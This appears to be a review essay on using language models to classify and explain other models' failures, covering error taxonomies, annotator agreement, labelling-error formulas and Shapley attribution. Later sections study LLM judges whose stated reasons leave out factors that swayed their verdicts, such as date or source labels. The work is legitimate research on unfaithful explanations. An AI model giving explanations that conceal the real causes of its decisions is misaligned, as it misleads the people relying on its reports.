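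More recent models still have trouble with long lists, at least on a related task. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models from 2025 and 2026 a list of 2,000 short items, each easy to label on its own, and asked which of two labels was more common. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements of the same items, and for some models the difference was about 90. Models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first.

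Chen and colleagues also read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list, and it typically stopped within the first 200. Instructions to consider every item, or to count in groups and add up the totals, did not consistently help.

The effect was still visible with 100 items. The worst arrangements often put all the items with one label in a block, which is unlikely in a shuffled list but could easily happen in a sorted log. Finding the more common label is a different task from grouping, but a model that writes a whole report from a single prompt also has to count, so the same effect may distort its counts. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* avoids very long prompts by working in batches.

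Embeddings did badly on the real failures, even though Chirkova and colleagues gave the algorithms that needed it the number of groups the person had made. They used embeddings from BERT, a 2018 model, so this was a weak version of the approach. Zhu and colleagues used newer embeddings on their six datasets and reported an average ARI of 0.25 with K-means, compared with 0.45 for their own method with GPT-4.1 mini.

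However, their prompt included a few worked examples for each dataset. Without these examples, their method's average fell to 0.32. On a dataset of named entities it fell from 0.53 to 0.06, the same as K-means. Much of a language model's advantage seems to come from its ability to follow instructions about which categories the researcher wants. Chirkova and colleagues' grouping prompt specifies only that failure types should be specific and able to apply to other cases, so it leaves the criteria for similarity to the model.

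The wording of the prompt also affects how many categories the model creates. On a set of scientific texts with 93 reference categories, the method of Zhu and colleagues produced 1,208 categories with a prompt that left the model fairly free to create new ones, and 70 with a prompt that strongly discouraged it. Chirkova and colleagues ask the model for fine-grained types and allow it to reuse an existing type only when it is really sure, which encourages splitting. GPT-4o's report on 34 instruction-following failures lists nine categories with at least two failures each. These cover 25 failures, and the other nine each had their own category, making 18 categories in all.

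### Why correct explanations can still lead to different groups

A model can explain failures correctly but group the explanations differently from a person. On the grade-school mathematics dataset, GPT-4o correctly explained 15 of the 17 failures (88.2%), but its groups had an ARI of only 0.04 with the person's. ARI is unstable with so few items, but the printed explanations also suggest a reason for the low score.

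In a problem about the profit from selling candles, the person wrote that the third step used the wrong formula and should have multiplied 20 by 2 instead of by 10. GPT-4o wrote that the system had applied the cost of supplies to each individual candle. In another problem, the person wrote that the last step left out a multiplication by 6. GPT-4o wrote that the system had not multiplied a discounted monthly rate by the number of months. In both problems, the person and GPT-4o described the same mistake, but the person identified the faulty step in the calculation, while GPT-4o explained the mistake in terms of what the numbers stood for.

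GPT-4o's categories follow the same pattern. One is "Calculation Error in Financial Estimation", another is "Miscalculation in Time Estimation", and a third concerns counting events. The candle problem and the monthly rate would both fit the financial category. The person's explanations would more naturally divide into wrong formulas, missing steps and slips in arithmetic.

The person's categories are probably more useful for improving the system. A calculator would prevent arithmetic slips but would not help a model that chooses the wrong formula, and a category for errors about money can contain both kinds of error. GPT-4o's report would mainly help someone decide which kinds of word problem to test further.

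### How far people would agree with each other

The low ARI on real failures has at least two sources, the explanations and the grouping. GPT-4o and the person each grouped the failures using their own explanations, so a wrong explanation may put a failure in the wrong group even if the grouping step works perfectly. This probably accounts for much of the disagreement on the lifestyle and writing forums, where GPT-4o explained fewer than a third of the failures correctly and the ARI was 0.00. Chirkova and colleagues could have separated the two sources by asking the model to group the explanations that people wrote, but all their tests on real failures used GPT-4o's explanations.

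Some of the disagreement is also a matter of taste. In the pizza-ordering data, the person put wrong toppings and wrong variables in separate groups, while GPT-4o put both under "Entity Mislabeling". Neither choice is clearly wrong. Even a fixed taxonomy can leave room for such choices. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes an existing taxonomy in which skipping a planned search can count as "Goal Deviation" or "Instruction Non-compliance", and in one case the annotation used both labels for the same behaviour.

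Chirkova and colleagues don't report how closely two people agree when they group the same failures independently, so it is unclear whether an ARI of 0.14 is far below what two people would achieve or fairly close to it. They also did all the labelling themselves, and people who designed the method may notice different things from a developer who only wants to fix a system.

The closest comparison suggests that people can disagree a great deal. In *Notrix* (2026), two outside researchers each had to sort six sets of 18 data-analysis notebooks into exactly four groups by workflow. The average ARI was 0.27 between the two people and 0.29 between the people and an algorithm. Because the researchers used diagrams instead of explanations and the number of groups was fixed, 0.27 can't serve as an upper limit for the qualitative judge. But it shows that an ARI near 1 is an unrealistic target for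 some grouping tasks.

People seem to agree more when someone else has already chosen the categories. In *RACER* (2024), two people assigned interview answers to categories that a language model had produced. They agreed with each other on 77% of the answers, and one agreed with the model on 78% and the other on 87%. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they aren't comparable with ARI values. Still, these results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the categories, which the qualitative judge leaves entirely to the model.

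### Newer models

There seems to be no direct retest of the qualitative judge with models from 2026. The nearest test is in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AdaMAST, derives failure categories from records of AI agents at work. Four model annotators then label further records with these categories. If the annotators don't agree well enough, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again. AdaMAST can therefore repair early choices, which the qualitative judge cannot do.

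Cemri and colleagues compared the resulting labels with those of human experts on an existing set of agent records. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.52 with the dataset's human-written categories, using the same kind of annotator panel for both. This result is encouraging, but it concerns broad areas of failure. Two annotators can agree on the broad area of a failure and still disagree about the specific reason for it, which is what Chirkova and colleagues tried to capture.

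Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, on interviews from one organisation. For each of six themes, every model read the same 15 interviews and drew up its own categories. The average number of categories ranged from 15 to 25 across models. When a model applied its own categories three times, the runs agreed well, averaging between 0.76 and 0.92 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. When different models applied one shared set of categories, agreement was about 0.69.

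Tamme and colleagues had no human grouping to compare with. Each model also drew up its categories only once per theme, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between runs. Still, a researcher who repeated the labelling with a single model would have seen mostly high agreement and would not have learned that another model divides the same interviews differently.

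## Applying one taxonomy to thousands of failures: ErrorAtlas and a study of compressed models

The qualitative judge creates new categories for each set of failures. To compare systems, a researcher can instead have a model apply one taxonomy to all their failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, which Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues published in January 2026, does this on a large scale. ErrorMap is their procedure for naming and grouping errors. ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy of 17 categories it produced from the wrong answers of 83 language models on 35 datasets.

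The datasets include mathematics and science questions, medical questions, programming tasks, and requests that require a model to call other software. To save computing time, the researchers analysed a random sample of about 10% of the errors, which came to 7,049 wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, was both the interpreter and the annotator model.

### How ErrorMap names and groups errors

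For each wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three other answers that the benchmark marked as correct. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The model works out from the correct answers what a good answer must contain or do.
2. It checks the wrong answer against each of these criteria and quotes the evidence.
3. It picks the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarises it in a sentence or two and gives it a short label.
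4. It reads the labels in batches of up to 500, drafts categories from the first batch and revises them with each later one. The list can have at most 25 categories.
5. It assigns the errors to the finished categories in batches of 50, using "Other" if none fits.

The researchers can repeat the last two steps inside a category to get subcategories.

This design avoids some weaknesses of the qualitative judge. The model has more than one reference to compare with, and later batches can change categories from earlier ones. But in the last step the model receives only its earlier descriptions of the errors, without the questions or answers, so it can't correct a wrong description.

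In one printed example, the tested model had to find the number of regions into which nine planes divide space. It answered 166, but the correct answer was 48. According to gpt-oss-120b, the tested model had wrongly assumed that the planes were in general position, which means roughly that none are parallel and no more than three meet at a point. However, nine planes in general position make 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 regions, not 166, so the tested model must have made another mistake as well. The error went into the category "Computation Error", which may be right, but the explanation is incomplete at best.

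The rule about the first major error also leaves room for judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It first stopped its search too early, without checking whether the largest number could be 9, but this did no harm because 9 gives no solutions. It then gave only one of the three solutions it had found, the orderings of 10, 10 and 1, as its final answer. The label "Incomplete solution set" could describe either error.

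### The most common category

The largest category in ErrorAtlas, with 15.6% of the errors, is "Missing Required Element", in which a model leaves out part of what the task requires. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of failure.

Their examples suggest that some of these failures depend on how the reference was written. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a Parkinson's drug, and described how it works. The reference lists tolcapone and 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides. The interpreter model labelled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List", although the question doesn't clearly require such a list. Many people who ask what a drug contains want to know the active ingredient, so the fault may lie in the reference, as with PaLM 2's meridian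 question.

The prompts also influence which errors appear. They instruct the interpreter model to describe weaknesses in the tested model's thinking and to avoid labels that don't correspond to a skill. For example, it should replace "Wrong multiple choice selection" with a label such as "Misinterpretation of concept". This may lead it to describe a slip in reporting the answer as a failure to understand. "Specification Misinterpretation" is the second-largest category, at 11.5%. "Answer Selection Error" still accounts for 4.4%, so the instruction didn't remove selection errors altogether.

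### Coverage and accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of the sampled errors. Most of the rest fell into rare or uninformative categories that the final taxonomy leaves out. The list therefore has few obvious gaps for these datasets, but high coverage is easy to reach with broad categories, since a single category called "wrong answer" would cover every error. Coverage also doesn't measure whether errors are in the right category.

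To test that, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. They gave it an error and two categories, the one gpt-oss-120b had assigned and another picked at random, and asked which fit better. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The test is easy to pass because a random alternative usually fits the error poorly. An arithmetic slip, for example, is plainly closer to "Computation Error" than to "Inappropriate Refusal". Suppose gpt-oss-120b had put every error into the second-best of the 17 categories. A perfect judge would reject the assigned category only when the random alternative was the best one, which would happen in 1 of 16 draws. gpt-oss-120b would therefore score about 94% without ever choosing the best category.

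The 92% therefore shows that the assigned categories are usually in the right area, but not whether the model can separate similar categories, such as "Missing Required Element" and "Incomplete Reasoning", or "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Computation Error". A developer comparing counts needs those distinctions. Offering the most similar category as the alternative would have been a harder and more useful test.

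### Are the explanations right?

The researchers tested the explanations separately. Qwen2.5-72B received each analysis by gpt-oss-120b, along with everything gpt-oss-120b had seen, and judged whether the analysis correctly explained the error. It accepted 91.1% of the analyses on average.

This is well above the roughly two thirds that Chirkova and colleagues' better interpreter models achieved. Newer models, easier tasks or the way the explanations were tested may account for part of the difference. Qwen2.5-72B didn't compare the explanations with a person's diagnosis, so it might accept a plausible account of the wrong cause. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that checking an explanation is generally easier than writing one, but add that this may not always hold and that using language models to analyse language models' mistakes is somewhat circular.

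A test with reworded prompts gives more reason for caution. The researchers ran the explanation step with three versions of the prompt and read 100 examples of the resulting labels. In 45%, the labels shared an underlying concept but one covered only part of the other. In 30%, they differed in how specific they were, and in the remaining 25%, they named different errors.

The researchers attribute these last cases to the fact that people can often describe an error in several ways. Their example is a model stating that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, which another molecule does. This could be a factual error or a confusion about what the two molecules do. But if both descriptions are fair, the count for each category partly depends on the wording of the prompt.

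The list of categories was more stable. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample of 15%, gpt-oss-120b produced a list that matched the original with 88% precision and 88% recall, by the researchers' own comparison. A smaller model with a 5% sample produced a list that matched 8 of the 10 most common categories but only 52% of the full list, and it had no category for factual errors. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". The researchers compared only the lists, so two runs could produce identical lists and still assign the same failure to different categories.

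### The comparison with a manual analysis

The only comparison with human diagnoses uses an earlier analysis of GPT-4o's errors on *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Expert annotators had determined the causes of 120 randomly chosen errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on the same benchmark, found five categories, and concluded that ErrorMap's distribution of GPT-4o's errors was similar to the experts'.

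The table pairs the categories by the meaning of their names. ErrorMap's shares come from the website OwnYourAI's summary of *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*.

| Kind of error | Expert annotators | ErrorMap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39% | 44% |
| Knowledge or facts | 35% | 12% |
| Calculation or mathematics | 12% | 24% |
| Understanding the question | 4% | 5% |
| Incomplete answer | – | 13% |
| Other | 10% | – |

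ErrorMap's shares for reasoning and for understanding the question are close to the experts'. But its share of mathematical errors is twice theirs, and its share of factual errors is about a third of theirs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count both factual errors and incomplete answers as gaps in knowledge, but even then ErrorMap's total is 25%, against the experts' 35%. The experts' sample had 120 errors, so the margin of error is about six percentage points for their calculation figure and eight or nine for their knowledge figure. Chance in that sample therefore probably doesn't explain the differences.

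Different definitions may explain why the experts' figures differ from ErrorMap's. The experts separated calculation errors from reasoning errors because a model can avoid calculation errors by using a calculator or a program. They often found that GPT-4o had the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong, and they counted some incorrect financial calculations as a lack of knowledge. In ErrorAtlas, by contrast, "Computation Error" has a subcategory for using the wrong formula, and ErrorMap's mathematical category for MMLU-Pro may be just as broad. A developer who read ErrorMap's figures might expect a calculator to prevent a quarter of GPT-4o's errors, but based on the experts' figures, it would prevent about an eighth.

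The same boundary affects one of the paper's main findings. Across MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning, the researchers estimate that about 44% of errors have little to do with reasoning. Computation errors make up 22% of all errors on these benchmarks. If choosing the wrong formula counts as poor reasoning, the estimate of 44% is too high.

Similar totals would also be weak evidence that ErrorMap labels individual errors as experts do, because it could label 20 reasoning errors as factual and 20 factual errors as reasoning without changing either total. A better test would have been to have ErrorMap label the same 120 errors as the experts and compare the labels one by one. This would also have shown how ErrorMap handles the 2% of errors that the experts traced to mistakes in the benchmark, for which ErrorAtlas has no category.

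### Six categories for compressed models

Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, wrote their own taxonomy and had people test it before relying on the counts. They studied quantization, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing its numbers with less precision. Earlier work had found that quantization hardly lowers accuracy, but they suspected that it might change how a model reasons even when the answers stay the same.

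The study of compressed models tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, storing each parameter in 32, 16 and 4 bits in turn. At each precision, each model answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and wrote out its reasoning, which gave 30,000 outputs. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, was then the annotator. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's full output. It labelled correct answers "No Failure" or "Hollow Convergence", and assigned wrong answers one of four kinds of failure.

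| Category | Answer | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Right | The reasoning shows every step and is sound |
| Hollow Convergence | Right | The reasoning is incomplete, skips steps or is impossible to verify |
| Shortcut Collapse | Wrong | The model skips required steps or makes unjustified leaps |
| Premise Hijacking | Wrong | The model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it |
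| Confidence Snowballing | Wrong | One early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning |
| Overcounting | Wrong | The model reaches a correct intermediate answer and then continues unnecessarily |

In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the share of wrong answers classified as "Shortcut Collapse" rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits, while "Confidence Snowballing" fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues concluded that strong compression makes the model skip steps, so it no longer produces long chains of reasoning in which an early mistake can spread.

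### Agreement between people and between models

To validate the taxonomy, two people with a background in language processing independently labelled 300 of the outputs. They agreed on 279, or 93%, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.906. They always agreed on the four kinds of wrong answer, and all 21 disagreements were about whether a right answer showed enough of its reasoning to count as "No Failure".

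These results show that people can apply the definitions consistently, although the evidence is thinner for the rare categories. The researchers then had models label another 600 outputs twice, in independent runs. The second run apparently used a different model, which the paper doesn't name. The two runs agreed on 71.3% of the outputs, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Category | Kappa between two people | Agreement between two model runs | Outputs in the model test |
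|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | 0.852 | 90.3% | 227 |
| Hollow Convergence | 0.723 | 82.2% | 73 |
| Shortcut Collapse | 1.000 | 80.6% | 155 |
| Premise Hijacking | 1.000 | 38.8% | 85 |
| Overcounting | 1.000 | 7.7% | 13 |
| Confidence Snowballing | 1.000 | 0.0% | 36 |

The models did best on right answers, where the two people had disagreed most, and worst on categories where the people had agreed completely. The two runs agreed on none of the 36 outputs under "Confidence Snowballing", so at least one run was wrong about each. The runs agreed on one of the 13 under "Overcounting".

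The labels for wrong answers are less reliable than the overall agreement of 71.3% suggests. The figures in the table imply that the runs agreed on about 88% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The counts seem to be those of the first run. If they are, a second run that labelled every wrong answer "Shortcut Collapse" would have agreed with the first on 155 of 289, or 54%. Even the 80.6% agreement for "Shortcut Collapse" may therefore be partly due to the model using this label too often.

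The written definitions may be less clear than one would expect from the kappa of 0.906. If a model starts from a wrong assumption but then reasons correctly, both "Premise Hijacking" and "Confidence Snowballing" seem to fit. The paper's printed examples add to the confusion, because two of them mark correct answers as wrong. In the example for "Shortcut Collapse", a car travels at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours, and the model skips the multiplication and correctly answers 150 miles. By the paper's own definitions, the label should be "Hollow Convergence". In the example for "Confidence Snowballing", Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the model correctly gives a total of 48. The researchers shortened the examples for printing, so the original outputs may have contained real errors.

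The two people may have shared an understanding of the categories that isn't in the definitions, and a model given only the definitions would lack it. Agreement between people shows only that people can use a taxonomy, so researchers still have to test separately whether a model can. Oladri and colleagues make this distinction and treat their results for the two least reliable categories as tentative. But they don't report how often Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the two people on the 300 outputs, which would have been the most direct test of the labels they used.

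Unreliable labels can also affect later experiments. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the text alone, which correct answers the annotator model had labelled "Hollow Convergence". The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers concluded that surface features can't reliably reveal this failure. They may be right, but mistakes in the annotator model's labels would also lower the score, even for a classifier that recognised hollow reasoning perfectly.

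### How labelling errors change a count

Low agreement shows that there are labelling errors, but their effect on a category's count depends on their direction. The effect can be calculated from the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of a category's true members that the annotator labels as members, and specificity is the share of non-members that it leaves out.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 failures, of which 50 are really calculation errors. The annotator model has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it finds 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 0.95, so it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 950 as calculation errors, which is 47.5 on average. The researcher reports a share of 8.75% (87.5 out of 1,000), although the true share is 5%. More than half of the failures in the category don't belong there.

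The general formula adds the true members that the annotator finds to the non-members that it wrongly includes:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this relationship for language models that judge answers. It has long been familiar in epidemiology, where a test for a disease misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. The formula can also take another form:

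observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

With the rates above, the observed share is 0.75 × true share + 0.05. A category with no true members would still appear to hold 5% of the failures. If an engineer halved the true share from 40% to 20%, the observed share would fall from 35% to 20%, so the improvement would look smaller than it was. The observed share is correct only when the true share is 20%, because the annotator overcounts smaller categories and undercounts larger ones.

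Rare categories are therefore especially vulnerable to mislabelling. In ErrorAtlas, "Error Detection Failure" contains 0.7% of the errors. An annotator model that wrongly assigned 0.7% of errors to it would produce a category of that size even if no such failure existed. The test that gave the 92% accuracy figure is much too coarse to rule this out.

The formula also applies when a model judges whether explanations are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, and so reports 100% regardless of how many are correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 91.1% of ErrorMap's explanations, but this figure means little unless we know how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct explanations. About 95% of ErrorMap's explanations are then correct if it accepts 20% of wrong ones, but only about 74% are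 if it accepts 80% of wrong ones. The researchers could have estimated this rate by giving the model explanations they knew to be wrong.

### When the errors differ between systems

Labelling errors can bias a comparison between two systems even when the same annotator model labels both, because the model may detect the same kind of failure more easily in one system's outputs than in the other's.

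For example, suppose 20% of system A's failures and 20% of system B's are really calculation errors, and the annotator model's specificity is 0.95 for both. A writes out every step, so the annotator model finds 90% of its calculation errors. B writes only brief answers, and the annotator model finds 60% of its calculation errors.

A: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 22%

B: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 16%

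In the report, A would appear to have more trouble with arithmetic than B, although the true shares are equal. A standard significance test would give a p-value of about 0.016 with 500 failures from each system, and about one in a million with 2,000 from each. The test accounts for chance in sampling the failures, but it assumes the labels are correct. Labelling errors can also hide a real difference. If A's true share were 13%, its observed share would be about 16%, the same as B's.

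*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a source of systematic bias in comparisons between models. It also reports that researchers routinely use a judge's scores without correcting them.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared three models on MMLU-Pro and found significant differences between the best and the worst in four of the five categories. GPT-4o, for instance, had a higher share of reasoning errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made more factual errors. These differences may be real, but the tests don't allow for labelling errors that vary by model. The researchers acknowledge that ErrorMap needs informative outputs and can't analyse a model that answers without explanation. It would probably work less well on a model that explains itself only briefly.

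The study of compressed models has a similar problem, because it reports a change in how much reasoning the models write down. A compressed model might make the same early mistake as before but leave out the steps that would reveal it. The annotator model would then label the answer "Shortcut Collapse" because of the missing steps. Oladri and colleagues regard the rise in this category as more robust than the fall in "Confidence Snowballing", since the two model runs agreed much better on "Shortcut Collapse". But each wrong answer gets only one label, so the 34 percentage points that "Shortcut Collapse" gained had to come from other categories, and the runs agreed poorly on all of those.

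A change in reasoning also explains another of the paper's results less well than the researchers suggest. They report that "Hollow Convergence" became significantly less common only in the two smallest models, and attribute this to size. Those two are Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the study's Mistral and Qwen models have 7 billion and showed no significant change. Model family therefore fits the pattern better than size. The annotator was also a Llama model, and might label its own family's outputs differently.

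Even so, labelling errors would have to be very large to explain the whole rise in "Shortcut Collapse" from 44% to 78%. Suppose the true share was 50% at both precisions. The annotator model would produce the observed 44% if it found 80% of the true cases and wrongly included 8% of the other failures. To reach 78% after compression, even if it found 95% of the true cases, it would have to wrongly include 61% of the others. Such a large shift seems unlikely, so part of the rise is probably real. To estimate how much, the researchers could have people label wrong answers at both precisions and use those labels to measure the annotator model's error rates.

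## Whether the stated reason is the real cause

Human labels can correct a category's count, but the reasons in that category may still be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is or how well it fits human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. Suppose a model gets a medical question wrong because it tends to choose option A, but the explanation it generates is that it confused two drugs with similar names. This explanation is plausible, since people do confuse such drugs, but it is unfaithful because the model would have chosen option A whatever the drugs were.

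Two people could agree completely that this explanation belongs under "Drug confusion", even though it doesn't give the real cause of the error, which reordering the options would reveal. A perfect grouping of such explanations would accurately describe the reasons models give for their errors, but a developer who responded by adding pharmacology texts to the training data probably wouldn't fix any of them.

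In Chirkova and colleagues' study, about a third of GPT-4o's explanations did not match a person's diagnosis. This comparison mainly tests plausibility unless the person has established the cause independently. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to change something and see whether the output changes too.

### Changing the labels but not the texts

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports such a test on five small open-weight language models from 2023 and 2024. Each model chose the better of two summaries and explained its choice. An interpreter model does a similar task when it picks a category for an error and justifies it.

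In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries, as paraphrases of each other. Two people who compared 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each judge then saw 1,000 pairs under several conditions:

- no labels
- "true" labels, which attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program
- flipped labels, which swapped these attributions
- placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information
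- flipped labels followed by the "true" ones, with a chance to revise the verdict

A language model wrote both summaries, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The table shows how many times each judge preferred summary 1 when giving only a verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
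| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Tapwal and colleagues measure how far verdicts follow the labels with an anchoring score:

anchoring = movement towards the verdict the label favours / all movement between verdicts

With "true" labels, summary 1 counts as the favoured verdict. Gemma's share of verdicts for summary 1 rose from 54% to 100%, so all the movement was in the favoured direction and the score is 1. With flipped labels, summary 2 counts as the favoured verdict, but Gemma's share for summary 1 still rose, to 80%, so the score is 0. All five judges scored 1 with "true" labels and about 0 with flipped ones.

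The experiment shows that irrelevant labels changed the verdicts, but not that the judges followed what the labels meant. The paper interprets the first result as strong anchoring and the second as resistance to misleading labels. But if the judges had preferred whichever summary was attributed to a language model, flipping the labels should have moved them towards summary 2, and all five moved towards summary 1. Labels of any kind may have made the judges favour the summary listed first, although Qwen's placebo result doesn't fit this explanation.

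The revision test has a similar problem. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the "true" labels replaced the flipped ones. But Mistral and Zephyr had always chosen summary 1 under both sets of labels, so any change must have been away from the verdict they gave when shown the "true" labels from the start. They may have changed simply because they were asked again. A control that repeated the same labels would show how often this happens.

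### What happened to the explanations

Mistral preferred summary 2 in 450 pairs without labels and in none of them with labels, although the texts were the same. If an explanation of one of these 450 changed verdicts mentions only the quality of the summaries, it leaves out the effect of the labels. This is probably the study's best evidence of unfaithful explanations.

Tapwal and colleagues' direct measurements are harder to interpret. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, they used embeddings to check whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. A score of 0.5 would mean that explanations were closer to each description equally often. Mistral's explanations scored about 0.43, Llama's 0.25 to 0.35 and the others' at most about 0.10, so even Mistral's leaned slightly towards the other label.

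They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict didn't change. By their formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to differ more than unrelated texts do, so these figures may use a different scale.

The results were clearer when Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary. That summary's share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail.

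### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, requires the judge to write notes before giving a verdict. The notes cover each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quote supporting passages. The judge then scores each summary using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, and the scores determine the verdict.

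This made the verdicts much more stable. Without labels, the judges called 824 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs ties, and none of the labels changed any judge's number of ties by more than 14. The judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels changed, and padding a summary raised its share by at most 2 points. Just telling the judges to consider the same four criteria did not have this effect. With that prompt, they called 710 to 840 pairs ties without labels but only 76 to 215 with "true" labels.

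However, a tie was nearly always the right answer, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored almost perfectly. The procedure also needs a test on pairs where one summary is slightly but clearly better. Stable notes can still be unfaithful, for example if a judge always picks the longer summary but always cites something else as its reason. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat stability under irrelevant changes as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

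### Causes that explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, separated the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of the text's position. They gave six judges pairs of answers, with one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. They also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the date.

On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations on the factual questions, but in only 0% and 5% on creative writing, where the date still shifted their verdicts by about 30 points. The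 prompt asked for a concise reason, which may justify some omissions, but hardly the omission of a factor with a 71-point effect.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines how six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, explained their own mistakes. After the models learned the correct answer, only 4 of their 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. One model referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, for example writing that it had treated enthusiasm for sports as a sign of youth. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer. Some may be true, but a model that has just learned it was wrong might blame itself whatever the cause.

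### Testing reasons by adding and removing them

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, then estimates how much each one matters. The language model sorts problems that need similar reasoning into small groups. For each wrong answer, it compares the written reasoning with a reference solution, finds where they diverge and proposes a reason. Yang merges similar reasons and keeps five per group, then adds these reasons to problems that the tested model solved, removes them from problems it failed, and measures how its accuracy changes.

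Reasons can interact, so Yang uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect among its contributors. Suppose a model's accuracy on some word problems depends on two features, an irrelevant number and a unit conversion:

| Features in the problem | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0 points |
| Irrelevant number | 70% | 20 points |
| Unit conversion | 80% | 10 points |
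| Both | 40% | 50 points |

If the irrelevant number comes first, it adds 20 points to the loss. If it comes after the unit conversion, it raises the loss by 40 points, from 10 to 50. Its Shapley value is the average, 30. The unit conversion adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full loss of 50 points. With five reasons there are 32 combinations to test, and each further reason doubles the number, so Yang keeps the lists short.

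In one group of school mathematics problems, "Area Calculation" had the highest value, 0.37, and in a group of logic puzzles, "Overlooking Constraints" had 0.25. When Yang repeated the procedure on samples of 40 problems, the lists of reasons overlapped well, but the rankings were less stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.33 and 0.44 across groups. A developer could use the list but shouldn't rely much on which reason comes first.

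The Shapley values also depend on each edit changing only the intended reason. Adding an area calculation to a problem may also make it longer and add a step. If the extra step causes the failure, it will be wrongly attributed to "Area Calculation". The list of reasons must include the real cause, because Shapley values can only divide the effect among the reasons listed. If an edit changes the correct answer, the new answer used for marking must be right.

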